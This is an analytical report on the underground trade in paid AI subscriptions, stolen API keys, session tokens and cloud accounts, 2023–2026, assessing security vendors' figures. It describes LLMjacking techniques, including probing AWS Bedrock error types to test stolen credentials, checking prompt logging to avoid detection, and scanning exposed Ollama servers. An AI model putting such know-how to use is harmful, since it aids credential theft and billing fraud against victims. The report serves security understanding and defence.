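# The criminal trade in paid AI accounts

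## What is sold and how criminal markets sell it

Criminal markets sell paid access to AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for much less than the providers charge. A provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs an AI model and sells access to it. Some of the access sold belongs to a victim whose password or key a thief has copied. In other cases the seller opened the account, perhaps on a free trial or under a false name, and breaks the provider's terms by reselling it. This resale is a grey market that overlaps with the trade in stolen access but does not always involve theft.

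In March 2026, the security company Flare reported that sellers in online fraud communities were offering AI accounts alongside email accounts, virtual private servers (rented shares of a machine in a data centre) and logins for other people's computers. Criminals have traded most of those other goods for well over a decade. Flare's article, which Digitpatrox reposted as *Paid AI Accounts Are Now a Hot Underground Commodity*, drew on hundreds of posts in these communities.

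People buy these accounts for four main reasons. The first is price. *Free tokens for sale*, by Okta, a company that sells login security, reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent on subscriptions. Second, some buyers want dozens of accounts, for automation or as spares against bans, without having to pass a phone and payment check for each one. Third, some live in countries such as China, Russia or Iran, where they cannot sign up directly or cannot pay with a local card. Fourth, some want anonymity, because investigators can trace a buyer through a payment method, as the malware researcher Fishbein points out in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*.

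### Four kinds of access

"AI access" in an advertisement can mean any of four goods, and it matters a good deal which.

A subscription login is a username and password for an account with a paid plan, such as ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro. A session token is data a browser keeps after login so that the site does not have to ask for the password on every page. Anyone who copies the token into another browser can continue the session without entering the password or passing any second security check. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. A cloud account is an account with a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud that rents out servers, storage and AI models, including Claude.

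| Good | Who pays for the use | How long it usually works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription login | The owner, if stolen; otherwise the seller, or the provider through a free trial | To the end of the paid or trial period, if nobody notices | A new password, a ban, a lapsed plan |
| Session token | The account's owner, under whatever plan the account has | Minutes to months, depending on the service | Expiry, or the owner or provider closing the session |
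| API key | The key's owner, for every request | No fixed term | Revocation, a spending cap, an empty balance |
| Cloud account | The owner, or the cloud supplier where free credits cover the use | Until the credits run out or somebody reads the bill | Spent credits, closure, the owner regaining control |

The lifetimes are the least reliable part of that table, but for session tokens there is at least one count. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines a batch of stealer logs that a Telegram channel gave away on 2 August 2026. A stealer log is the data taken from one computer by an infostealer, a type of malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys. The batch covered 5,871 computers and contained 561 different Anthropic session tokens, of which 164, or 29 per cent, had not yet expired. Of the 9,829 Google session tokens, 9,213 had not yet expired.

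Many of the Google sessions in the count may belong to people who have never opened Gemini, because Google uses one login for all its services. Okta's conclusion that AI-related session tokens turned up on most of the infected machines is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. Anthropic's tokens turned up on 404 machines, about 7 per cent. An unexpired session token may still fail, because the owner has logged out or an employer that watches for such leaks has closed the session. Changing the password may leave open sessions running, according to *The Rise of Service-Centric Credential Compilations*, the security vendor Constella's account of how thieves repackage stolen data.

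Evidence on how long leaked API keys keep working is mixed. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, retested a set of credentials of every kind that had been valid in 2022 and found that over 64 per cent still worked in January 2026 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Fishbein looked only for AI keys, in files that people had uploaded to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and found 647, of which about 99.5 per cent no longer worked. Many of the files were old, and Fishbein also suspects that AI providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them.

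Both results make sense if AI providers search for leaked keys and many other services leave that to the keys' owners. By February 2026, Google had begun cutting exposed keys off from Gemini and was planning to block them automatically, according to the United Nations University (UNU). But a provider can revoke only the leaked keys it finds, so a key copied from somebody's laptop and sold privately probably lasts longer than one in a public file. The free batch of stealer logs contained 24 AI keys that still worked.

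How long a login or cloud account lasts depends largely on whether there is a victim to notice its misuse. One seller told Okta's researchers that a "created" account for an AI video service, at $40, was a better buy than a hacked one, because hacked accounts get shut down sooner. The reasoning is sound, though the seller had a record of cheating customers. A newly opened cloud account has no victim, and its value is largely the free credit that the supplier gives new customers. In July 2026 AWS gave new customers $100 in credit that they could spend on AI models, and up to $100 more for completing certain tasks. *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026), a survey of account shops by the domain-tracking company DomainTools, describes one that offered AWS accounts at $30, $45 and $70. DomainTools guesses that the three prices reflect different amounts of credit or computing quota. If the $30 account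 came with the basic $100 credit, its buyer paid 30 cents for each dollar of credit.

### Flat fees and metered use

Providers charge in two ways. One is a subscription, which has a flat monthly fee, from about $20, and limits on use. A stranger who gets into a subscriber's account can use up the allowance and read the saved conversations, but the fee stays the same, and the provider pays for the extra computing.

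Providers normally charge for API keys and cloud accounts by use. They count the tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) that go into the model and come out of it, multiply each count by a price, and add up the results. The total has no upper limit, so a thief can run many programs at once, day and night, and the charges mount until somebody notices. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect whose April bill came to $25,000 for use he had never authorised, enough to pay for a $20-a-month subscription for 104 years.

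A stolen key allows almost unlimited spending only if its owner has not restricted it. OpenAI, Anthropic and others let customers cap a key's usage, and customers can also restrict a key to particular network addresses so that it fails anywhere else. Security researchers call running models on stolen credentials at the victim's expense "LLMjacking", from "large language model". Metered access is also easy to divide among customers, which suits relay services, resellers that pass other people's requests to a provider through their own accounts.

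### How account markets work

The methods used to sell paid AI accounts are older than the accounts themselves. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months as customers for *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), which is still the best study of the inside of an account market. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants at a median price of four cents. Individual merchants kept their prices roughly steady and filled 70 per cent of orders within a day. Some gave buyers 48 hours to request replacements for accounts that did not work. The merchants were also customers, relying on cheap email accounts, services that solve the "prove you are human" puzzles, and thousands of hijacked computers to hide how many accounts came from one place. Eight merchants tried to cheat by delivering duplicates, and somebody logged back into 10 per cent of the accounts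 after the sale.

The whole trade divides labour in this way. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) traced purchases on criminal forums and found that account sellers bought malware and proxies (relays that disguise where a connection comes from), while other users bought servers to guess the passwords of email accounts. Servers help to produce accounts, and accounts help to produce spam and more accounts, so it is natural for one shop to sell both. Other suppliers specialise in getting accounts past phone checks. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes a Latvian group, arrested in October 2025, whose 40,000 SIM cards had been used to open more than 49 million online accounts.

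Criminals sell stolen logins in bulk, then resell them individually. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) modelled asking prices at Genesis Market, which sold access to infected computers, as $6.26 plus five cents for each online service whose login came with the machine. By that formula, a computer with 100 stolen logins would list at about $11. Sellers asked $1 to $30 for a single account that had been checked and found to work. One working login could therefore cost more than access to the whole computer it came from, and the difference pays for sorting and checking.

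Much of that work is automated. *The Cynicism of Modern Cybercrime* (2021) describes sellers of streaming accounts who bought leaked passwords in bulk and used software to try them on other services, counting on people to reuse them. They then sold the working logins in ordinary web shops, some with a one-week warranty. According to Kirk, sellers of AI session tokens now also advertise "checkers", programs that test whether the stolen data is still valid. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) also distinguishes between credentials sold in bulk, which nobody vouches for, and validated ones that come with details of the victim.

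Sellers use forums, chat channels and ordinary websites. *Steal, Deal and Repeat* describes sellers who advertise and build a reputation on forums, then move to encrypted chat channels to make deals. Channels for stealer logs often charge a subscription of tens to hundreds of dollars, and the batch that Okta examined was a free sample of the kind used to attract subscribers. Ordinary websites are much busier than forums, at least for social media accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted over 38,000 listings on open marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground forums. The forum listings gave little detail, and bulk prices were often unclear.

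Account shops on the open web look much like other online shops. Those in DomainTools' August 2026 survey post price lists, and one delivers automatically around the clock. One shop charged $20 for an old Twitter account and $9 for a new one, because older accounts get past filters that flag new accounts more easily. A Vietnamese-language shop listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok accounts alongside Gmail addresses and VPN subscriptions, accepted cryptocurrency, and took bulk orders.

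Counts of such sites are a poor measure of the size of the trade. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2024) reported more than 100 new domains in one month, but 128 of the domains it lists carried nearly identical pages about Google advertising accounts. These pages all linked to one another, apparently to raise another site's search ranking.

Buyers have nobody to complain to if a purchase fails. Reputation, escrow (a third party holds the money until the goods arrive) and replacement guarantees partly make up for this, but none of them is necessary to attract interest. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers of AI access who quickly drew interest and endorsements despite being new to the markets. One of them offered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

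### A test for a standard good

Flare's headline called AI accounts a commodity. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) defines the word more strictly. A commodity's units must be interchangeable and several vendors must compete to supply it, so that buyer and seller can deal once, as strangers. The paper examined 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions on eight anonymous markets between 2011 and 2017. Many of the criminal services on offer were niche products with modest sales, so an advertisement alone does not prove that anyone is buying. The paper concluded that commoditization was "a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed".

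Together with what the account studies show about prices, delivery and replacements, this gives a test with five parts. AI access is a standard good to the extent that:

1. its units are interchangeable, so that a buyer does not care which ChatGPT Plus account arrives;
2. sellers post prices instead of haggling over each deal;
3. supply comes in bulk, and a buyer who wants a hundred more next week can have them;
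4. sellers guarantee what they sell and replace what fails;
5. it sells beside the other tools of the trade, such as email accounts, servers and phone numbers.

Selling accounts beside other tools is the easiest condition to meet, since a shop only has to add a line to its catalogue. Bulk supply and honoured guarantees are much better evidence, but an observer cannot confirm either from advertisements alone. Thomas and colleagues were able to check both because they placed 144 orders and tried the goods.

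Streaming logins come close to meeting every criterion. Access to a large company's network does not, because its price depends on the victim's size, revenue and location, sellers sometimes auction it, and the most valuable access is sold privately. A month of ChatGPT Plus looks more like a streaming login, while a company's cloud account looks more like network access, since its value depends on its quota and on how closely anyone watches the bill.

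## 2023 to January 2026, from stolen ChatGPT logins to organised resale

### Stolen ChatGPT logins in 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about four months people were trading stolen accounts for it. In a bulletin of 17 April 2023, Check Point Research (2023), the research arm of a security company, warned that this trade was growing and focused on premium accounts. Check Point's longer article, *New ChatGPT4.0 Concerns*, dates the increase to March.

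Most of the thieves sold the accounts, but some gave a few away to advertise their other services. One posted four premium logins for free. Check Point concluded from the list's layout that the thief had tested leaked passwords with an account checker, as sellers of streaming accounts had done for years. Another forum user offered a settings file that adapted a checker to OpenAI's login page and allowed 50 to 200 attempts a minute.

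Other sellers opened new accounts instead of stealing existing ones. On 20 March 2023, one began advertising a "lifetime" upgrade to ChatGPT Plus for $59.99, or $24.99 if the buyer shared the account with another customer. OpenAI charged $20 a month, so the full-price offer cost about the same as a three-month subscription. Check Point thinks the seller paid OpenAI with stolen cards, because the low price is hard to explain otherwise. If so, the upgrade probably lasted only until the cardholder or the bank noticed the charges. Several forum users still vouched for the service.

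According to Check Point, people wanted these accounts to get round OpenAI's country blocks and to read the owners' recent stored queries, which could include personal information or details of an employer's products. Check Point did not estimate how many accounts changed hands.

On 20 June 2023, Group-IB (2023), a Singapore-based security company, published the first large count of stolen ChatGPT logins. It had searched the stealer logs traded on criminal markets between June 2022 and May 2023, and found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins. About 40 per cent of the logins came from the Asia-Pacific region. Group-IB thought the chat history was the main danger, since employees were pasting confidential letters and program code into ChatGPT, which kept every conversation by default.

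Oddly, the count starts five months before ChatGPT was released. Group-IB's head of threat intelligence told TechTarget's *ChatGPT users at risk for credential theft* that the monthly number had risen consistently since June 2022. The earliest logins were presumably for OpenAI's older products, but there cannot have been many of them. In February 2024 the news agency AAP carried a second Group-IB release, which reported more than 130,000 infected machines for June to October 2023, 36 per cent more than in January to May. That puts the January-to-May figure at about 96,000 and leaves only about 5,000 of the original 101,134 for the last seven months of 2022.

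The monthly peak rose from 26,802 logs in May 2023 to 33,080 in October. This is weak evidence of growing criminal demand, because infostealers copy whatever logins a browser has saved. The number of stolen ChatGPT logins would have risen with the number of ChatGPT users even if thieves had no interest in those logins. Group-IB also did not separate paid accounts from free ones.

### What was on offer in 2024

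*Hackers Are Stealing GenAI Credentials*, published by the security company eSentire in or after July 2024, is the source of the next widely quoted figure. It describes criminals offering the usernames and passwords of about 400 generative AI accounts a day, mainly on Russian-language markets. On average, more than 200 of these were for OpenAI. The rest included logins for Quillbot (a writing assistant), Notion (a note-taking service with AI features) and Replit (a tool for writing software).

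These are credentials offered for sale, not paid accounts that were sold. A listed login may belong to a free account, no longer work, appear on several markets at once, or never sell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stolen GenAI Accounts Flood Dark Web With 400 Daily Listings* correctly uses "listings" in its headline, but its text describes the 400 as "being sold". No counts of sales appeared until 2026, when the security company Kasada published some.

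Even as a count of offers, the figure depends heavily on which markets a company watches. Group-IB's peak of 33,080 logs in October 2023 averages more than 1,000 a day for ChatGPT alone, about five times eSentire's number for OpenAI the following year. Supply probably did not fall by four-fifths in between. The two companies watched different markets, and Group-IB counted logs while eSentire counted posted credentials.

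A stealer log cost $10, according to eSentire. That price covered every login in the log, including any for a bank or an employer's network, so we can infer very little from it about the price of a ChatGPT login.

A shop called LLM Paradise sold stolen API keys for GPT-4 and Claude from $15 each, and its owner advertised them on TikTok. eSentire gives $5 to $30 per million tokens as the typical price of OpenAI's models. At those rates, a buyer would recover the $15 after using between 500,000 and 3 million tokens, if the key lasted that long. The shop had closed by the time eSentire wrote about it, and eSentire's researchers could not establish why, but the TikTok advertisement was still online.

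### LLMjacking

Thieves were also turning to cloud accounts, which have open-ended bills. Brucato (2024) described their methods that May in *LLMjacking*. Brucato worked at Sysdig, a cloud-security company whose researchers coined the term.

The attackers broke into a server through a known flaw in its outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They copied the cloud credentials they found and used them to access an AWS account. They then checked whether the account could run Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models.

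To do this, they sent a request with an invalid setting, which Bedrock was bound to reject, and looked at the type of error that came back. One type meant that the account had no permission to use Claude, and another meant that it had permission and only the setting was wrong. The intruders also checked whether the account was recording prompts, so they could avoid accounts whose owners might read them. Brucato traced the requests to a script that could test credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI.

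After testing a credential, a thief could use it or sell access to it. Brucato's evidence for resale was indirect. The script's code mentioned an open-source reverse proxy, a program that holds many keys and forwards users' requests through them without revealing them. Requests with that program's signature also arrived during the attack. A thief who only wanted to use Claude personally would have little need for such a program, so resale was a good guess. But Sysdig had not yet seen a sale, and eSentire said it lacked evidence of how criminals were using the models.

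The article's best-known figure is a possible cost to the victim of more than $46,000 a day. Brucato reached it as follows:

- Claude 2 cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 per 1,000 tokens of output, an average of $0.016.
- AWS let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, meaning each group of data centres. At the average price, that is $8 a minute.
- There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so one region would cost $11,520.
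- Four regions would cost $46,080.

Brucato presents this figure as the worst case, in which the thief uses the full quota in four regions without a pause for 24 hours. The calculation also assumes equal amounts of input and output. With input alone the total would be $23,040, and with output alone $69,120. Incidents such as those Google described in 2026 are a better guide to companies' actual losses.

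Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimated maximum cost to more than $100,000 a day, because the newer Claude 3 Opus cost two to three times as much to run. Its researchers had by then spent several months recording what thieves did with Bedrock, and had logged more than 85,000 requests. Nearly nine-tenths of these came on two days, with 61,000 in three hours on 11 July and 15,000 on 24 July. Sysdig also reported a tenfold increase in requests during July, but with traffic this uneven, one or two heavy users could account for it.

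About 95 per cent of the prompts were for role-play, in which the model plays a character in a story or conversation. Roughly 80 per cent were in English and 10 per cent in Korean. The researchers could read prompts only from thieves who had not checked whether the account was recording prompts, so the sample excludes more careful thieves. Professional resellers are more likely than hobbyists to be careful.

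One of the careless users was a student at a Russian university who used stolen AWS credentials to get Claude's help with a final-year project, a chatbot that would tell students their timetables and grades. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so the student was getting round a country block, much as buyers of ChatGPT accounts had done in 2023.

### Access by the month

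By February 2025, Sysdig had found sales of access, which it had not found the year before. *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy whose operator sold 30 days of access for $30 through an online shop. Customers got a password for the proxy but never saw the keys it used. Relay services of this kind later became common.

The proxy published running totals, and the researchers saved a copy. The proxy had handled 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days. At the time of the copy, 18 people were using it, and it held 32 OpenAI keys, two Google keys, one AWS key and one Azure key. Claude 3 Opus, supplied through AWS, made up most of the cost.

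The proxy's own software put the cost at $21,868, but it priced every token as input, which is cheaper than output. Sysdig recalculated with the average of the two prices and got $49,596. The true cost is probably between the two, and perhaps nearer the lower figure, because a chat program normally resends the earlier conversation with every new message, so input outweighs output. The two estimates work out to about $4,800 and $10,800 a day for the whole proxy, well below the ceilings of 2024 but still a great deal of money for the owners of a few dozen keys.

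At $30 for 30 days, or $1 a day, the operator would have needed between 4,800 and 10,800 customers to cover the official price of the tokens. Only 18 people were online, so it is very unlikely that the operator had that many. The offer made financial sense only because somebody else was paying for the tokens.

Sysdig found more than 20 proxies in all. Many served communities on 4chan and Discord that used the models for sexual content and role-play, and some operators shared access for free. Thieves had also started to test cloud credentials for AI access before selling them. One program sorted AWS keys by which versions of Claude they could run, and another checked the subscription tier and usage limits of OpenAI keys. A buyer could now pay more for a key known to run an expensive model.

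New models reached the proxies quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and by the next day a programmer had added it to one version of the proxy software. Another proxy held 55 DeepSeek keys.

Some of the article's larger sums are unreliable because the researchers obtained them by asking ChatGPT, according to an appendix. These include estimates of $583,200 a month for running GPT-4 around the clock and nearly $13 million for an IBM service.

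### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The thieves in Sysdig's reports needed a password or key. In the winter of 2025–26, researchers at the security company Pillar Security found a group looking for AI servers that required neither. For 40 days from December, the researchers ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a badly protected system and records what intruders do to it. They published their findings on 28 January in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026).

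Many companies run AI models on their own machines, using free software such as Ollama or vLLM. If they put one on the internet without a login, anyone who finds it can use the model. The same mistake can expose test systems, customer-service chatbots and MCP servers, which connect an AI model to files, databases and other programs.

Cohen and Fogel describe an operation in three stages. First, automated scanners searched the internet for exposed AI servers, with help from public search engines that index connected machines. Two to eight hours after a server turned up, a second set of machines tested it by trying placeholder keys, which programmers use during development and forget to remove, then listing the available models and assessing the quality of their answers. The third stage was a shop called "The Unified LLM API Gateway", which sold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts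 of 40 to 60 per cent. It advertised on Discord and Telegram, took cryptocurrency and PayPal, and rented its servers in the Netherlands from a host with thousands of abuse reports.

Cohen and Fogel attribute the operation to somebody who goes by "Hecker". The shop's administration page greeted visitors with that name, which is good evidence for the alias, but they give no real name and report no arrest.

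Cohen and Fogel's account of the testing explains how the shop could have obtained some of its stock, but probably not all of it. An exposed Ollama server normally runs models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. It cannot supply Claude or GPT unless its owner has connected it to a paid account. A shop offering more than 30 providers must therefore have found some servers that held commercial keys, had another source, or listed things it could not deliver.

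The most frequently repeated number from the investigation is 35,000 "attack sessions". SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* attributes them all to the operation, but Cohen and Fogel attribute them to "multiple threat actors" in the longer version of their report. One of these was running a separate campaign against MCP servers, which made up 60 per cent of the traffic by late January. The researchers found no confirmed link between that campaign and the shop. Their average of 972 sessions a day is slightly puzzling, because 35,000 sessions over 40 days would be 875 a day, while 972 fits a period of 36 days.

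Cohen and Fogel do not define a session, but a similar count suggests how little one may involve. On 8 January 2026, GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reported 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers since October. GreyNoise, which monitors scanning across the internet, traced 80,469 of them to just two machines over eleven days. It also listed the commonest messages they sent:

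| Message to the decoy | Times sent |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| How many states there are in the United States | 27,778 |
| The same question, plus the date and the model's name | 17,979 |
| Nothing at all | 8,073 |
| How many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

That is about 1.1 messages per session. The questions were meant to find out which model, if any, would answer. One of the two machines, responsible for 30,514 sessions, has the same network address as the machine that Cohen and Fogel connect with the shop's testing. If Pillar counted in roughly the same way, its 35,000 sessions were mostly brief tests of a single decoy, rather than separate thefts, victims or customers. Some may not have been criminal, since GreyNoise thought that a smaller campaign in its own data was probably the work of security researchers or people looking for bugs to report.

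Marketplaces for stolen AI access existed before the operation that Cohen and Fogel call the first LLMjacking marketplace anyone had documented and attributed. LLM Paradise had sold stolen keys by early 2024, and the $30 proxy was selling monthly access a year before Pillar's report, though the attribution may well have been new. In *LLMjacking*, a February retrospective, Sysdig strategist Morin (2026) says the operation turned a theoretical prediction about commercial resale into reality, but Sysdig's own report on the proxy had already documented such resale. Pillar added an account of the whole chain, with one group apparently finding the servers, testing them and running the shop.

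### The price list of December 2025

While Pillar's decoy was running, other sellers were offering ordinary subscriptions at holiday prices. eSentire collected their advertisements in December 2025 and asked one seller for prices the advertisements left out. In the list, "shared" means that someone else also uses the account, and "upgrade" means that the seller adds a paid plan to the buyer's own account.

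| Offer | Seller's price | Official price | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ChatGPT Plus, one month | $6.99 | $20 | 65% |
| Shared ChatGPT Plus, one year | $34.99 | $240 | 85% |
| Shared ChatGPT Pro, one month | $24.99 | $200 | 88% |
| Shared ChatGPT Pro, three months | $59.99 | $600 | 90% |
| ChatGPT Pro on an account the seller opened, one month | $80 | $200 | 60% |
| Upgrade to ChatGPT Plus, one month | $15 | $20 | 25% |
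| Upgrade to ChatGPT Pro, one month | $120 | $200 | 40% |
| Upgrade to ChatGPT Go, one year | $20 | $54 | 63% |
| Perplexity Pro voucher, one year | $9.99 | $200 | 95% |
| Upgrade to Google AI Pro, 15 months | $35 | $404.85 | 91% |

The official prices for longer periods are the monthly price multiplied by the number of months, except for Perplexity, an AI search service that sells a yearly plan. At the time, OpenAI sold ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan, only in India and Indonesia, so buyers elsewhere were also paying to get round that limit.

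Privacy explains much of the difference between the ChatGPT prices. A month of Pro cost $24.99 on a shared account, $80 on an account that the seller had opened and could still access, and $120 on the buyer's own account. Even the buyer's own account was not fully private, because the buyer had to give the seller its email address and password.

The seller of the shared Plus accounts promised to sell each one only once, so the buyer would share it only with the "original owner". Another seller put five customers on one account. The first seller promised a free replacement if anything went wrong, but only within a month of purchase, even if the buyer had paid for a year. A year cost the same as five separate months, so a buyer who expected the account to fail within five months would have done better to pay monthly and get a new warranty each time.

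eSentire thinks the sellers probably paid for plans with stolen credit cards, which cost $5 to $20 each, or took existing accounts from stealer logs. On that basis it estimates that a seller could make three to six times the cost of a card. The estimate leaves out cards that the provider declines and accounts that the seller has to replace, so real profits were probably lower.

The business also looks small. The seller of the shared accounts claimed to have sold 168 Plus accounts, 51 Pro accounts and 17 Perplexity vouchers, but eSentire could not confirm these numbers. Those sales would have brought in between about $2,600, if every customer chose the shortest period, and about $9,100, if every customer chose the longest.

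Alexander Feick of eSentire expects that many buyers of shared accounts are criminals who use them for phishing and buy a new one every few weeks, when the old one is banned. Some of the advertising was aimed at people other than criminals, and one seller recommended ChatGPT Plus for helping children with schoolwork and as a "virtual friend" for the lonely.

Stealer logs cost $10, the same as in 2024. A buyer who only wanted ChatGPT could get a month of shared Plus, with a warranty, for $7.

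## Early 2026, the March report and the first sales counts

eSentire's December price list came from only a few sellers. Broader evidence followed in the spring of 2026, when Flare surveyed advertisements for paid AI accounts and Kasada (2026), a company that protects websites against bots, published the first counts of sales.

### Flare's survey of advertisements

Flare wrote and sponsored the article, which appeared on 25 March on BleepingComputer, a computer security news site. Flare sells a service that monitors criminal markets and chat channels for its customers' data, and the article recommends that kind of monitoring. Digitpatrox's copy also invites readers to search for their own AI accounts for free. Flare therefore had a reason to make the market look large, although it hedged most of its claims.

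In the hundreds of posts that Flare's analysts studied, sellers offered ChatGPT Plus and Pro, Claude Pro, Perplexity Pro and various kinds of API access. Some bundled several AI services, and others sold Microsoft Copilot together with an Office 365 account. The Copilot offers may be the same office logins that criminals were selling long before Copilot existed, now advertised under its name, since Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software.

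Sellers often advertised AI accounts alongside developer tools, services for getting past identity checks, email accounts and rented servers. Flare concluded that the accounts had joined an existing trade in access and identities. This is the article's best-supported finding, because the advertisements show what else each seller offers and no guesses about sales or sources are needed.

Some sellers promised "no limits" or "fewer restrictions". Flare thought many of these promises read like exaggerated advertising, and it was probably right. OpenAI runs the model behind a ChatGPT account and applies the same safeguards to whoever logs in, so a reseller cannot simply switch them off.

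The article gives no count of sales or sellers. The hundreds of posts could come from hundreds of people or from a dozen who advertise every week. Endorsements, such as those for the two newcomers Sophos observed, do not prove that anyone paid, because a seller's friends can write them.

Flare also has little evidence on prices. It says that sellers did not always state them clearly, and it infers "a meaningful price gap" from how often the posts stressed affordability. eSentire's *Hackers Are Celebrating Holidays Big This Year*, which contains the December price list, is much better evidence of the discounts.

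Flare admits that its data do not directly document how sellers got their accounts. It infers most of the supply routes from the wording of the posts, and some of the clues have other plausible explanations:

| Clue in the posts | Flare's inference | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Old Gmail or Outlook accounts | Thieves are reusing stolen logins | Somebody opened the accounts years ago in order to sell them |
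| Virtual phone numbers | Sellers are opening AI accounts in bulk | Buyers want the numbers for their own sign-ups |
| Gift codes and trials | Sellers are exploiting promotions | Sellers bought the codes, perhaps with stolen cards |
| Talk of shared access | Several customers use one subscription | None needed, as eSentire's sellers said this openly |
| API keys | Sellers also offer access for programs | The keys may be stolen, or may come from accounts the seller opened |

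The old email accounts are the weakest sign of theft. Account shops charge more for older accounts, so an old address is as likely to come from a seller who registered it and let it age as from a thief.

Flare had evidence from outside the posts for one further route. Its researchers had found exposed keys on Docker Hub, a site where programmers share packaged software. This shows that thieves could find keys there, but not that these sellers did.

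### From six sales a day to 3,845

Kasada's research team monitors marketplaces where criminals sell accounts of all kinds. On 29 April 2026 it reported that customers there had bought an average of six paid AI accounts a day "three months ago", presumably meaning the last quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they bought 3,845 a day, about 640 times as many.

Kasada's *Q2 2026 Threat Report* (2026) records more than 14,000 sales across the second quarter. Nearly 94 per cent were ChatGPT products, and prices ranged from $7 to $60, depending on the type and length of access.

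Sales fell by about 96 per cent from the first quarter to the second. The drop is easy to miss because Kasada gave a daily rate for the first quarter and a total for the second. The first-quarter rate was 3,845 sales a day, or about 346,000 over the 90 days, while the second-quarter total works out to about 154 a day. The second-quarter rate was still about 25 times as high as in late 2025.

Kasada is right that sales stayed well above their 2025 level after the spike, but they had fallen by 96%. Its claim that the spike "has consolidated into a steady, high-volume market" understates that fall. Nor can one total for three months show that sales were steady, because 14,000 could mean 154 every day or many in April and almost none in June.

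The fall has several possible explanations, and Kasada does not say in its summary which is right. Sales of all kinds of account fell in the second quarter, so the fall in AI accounts may have been part of a general decline. Few sellers left. Kasada counted 6,189 active sellers in the first quarter and 6,076 in the second, with 97.6 per cent carrying over. One or two large suppliers of AI accounts could still have stopped, perhaps because a provider closed a free trial they had been exploiting. The category may also have changed, since Kasada referred to "paid AI accounts" in April and to "legitimate AI accounts" in the later report.

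Flare's survey lists Claude, Copilot and Perplexity alongside ChatGPT, but they sold far less than ChatGPT on the marketplaces Kasada counted. Everything other than ChatGPT accounted for about 840 sales there in the second quarter, or nine a day. This does not mean that criminals had little interest in Claude, because a count of account sales may leave out people who buy API keys or pay a relay service.

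### How much weight the jump can bear

It is not certain that 3,845 was the average for the whole first quarter. Kasada's April post suggests that it was, by comparing it with an earlier "average". But RH-ISAC's *Inside the Account Fraud Economy* (2026), which presents Kasada's data to an association of retail and hospitality companies, says that daily sales "jumped" from 6 to 3,845 in the quarter. That could describe a rise that happened during those three months. The difference matters a good deal:

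| What 3,845 a day might be | First-quarter sales | Revenue if every account cost $7 | Fall in the average daily rate by the second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average for the whole quarter | 346,000 | $2.4 million | 96% |
| The rate on the last day, after an even rise from six | 173,000 | $1.2 million | 92% |
| The average for one exceptional week, with 154 a day the rest of the time | 40,000 | $280,000 | 65% |

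The first row is the most natural reading of Kasada's words. The others are only illustrations, but sales fell sharply in all three.

The starting figure of six sales a day looks too low. At that rate, customers would have bought about 550 AI accounts in the last quarter of 2025 across all the marketplaces Kasada tracked. Yet the one small seller of shared accounts whom eSentire interviewed that December claimed 236 sales. The seller may have been lying, or may have taken longer than three months to make them. Still, Kasada was probably missing many of the places where people bought AI accounts. If it then began to watch more of them, some of the 640-fold rise came from better coverage. Because the starting figure is so small, finding six more sales a day in 2025 would also have halved the multiple.

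Kasada says the rise took place "against essentially flat supply", which is puzzling. A large unsold stock could absorb a surge in demand, and other parts of the account market have one. RH-ISAC reports 145,317 sales of retail accounts in the first quarter and a maximum stock of more than 5.4 million, or 37 in stock for each one sold. But a paid AI subscription often lapses after a month, so it would make little sense for sellers to hold hundreds of thousands of them while selling six a day. Either sellers replaced stock as fast as it sold, or many of the accounts were not ordinary monthly subscriptions.

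Kasada's public summaries do not explain how it recognises a sale. It also tracks the stock in each shop, so it may count a fall in stock as sales. If so, a seller who deleted 10,000 dead logins would appear to have sold 10,000 accounts.

These counts cannot be combined with eSentire's 2024 figure of 400 a day to show a trend, because eSentire counted logins offered for sale.

Kasada concludes from the jump that paid AI has become "operational infrastructure" for criminals because free versions are no longer good enough for them. Sales figures cannot establish this, since they do not show who bought the accounts or why. Some buyers may have wanted cheap homework help, which one of the sellers eSentire described advertised, or a way around a country block. Kasada also wrote in an April post that experienced bot developers remained hesitant about AI and that some fraudsters still ran their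 businesses on spreadsheets.

Kasada's conclusion does not seem to depend much on sales either. In April, the company wrote that criminals had moved from experiment to infrastructure in the first quarter. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) then dated the same change to the second quarter, when sales of AI accounts were far lower.

### What the sales were worth

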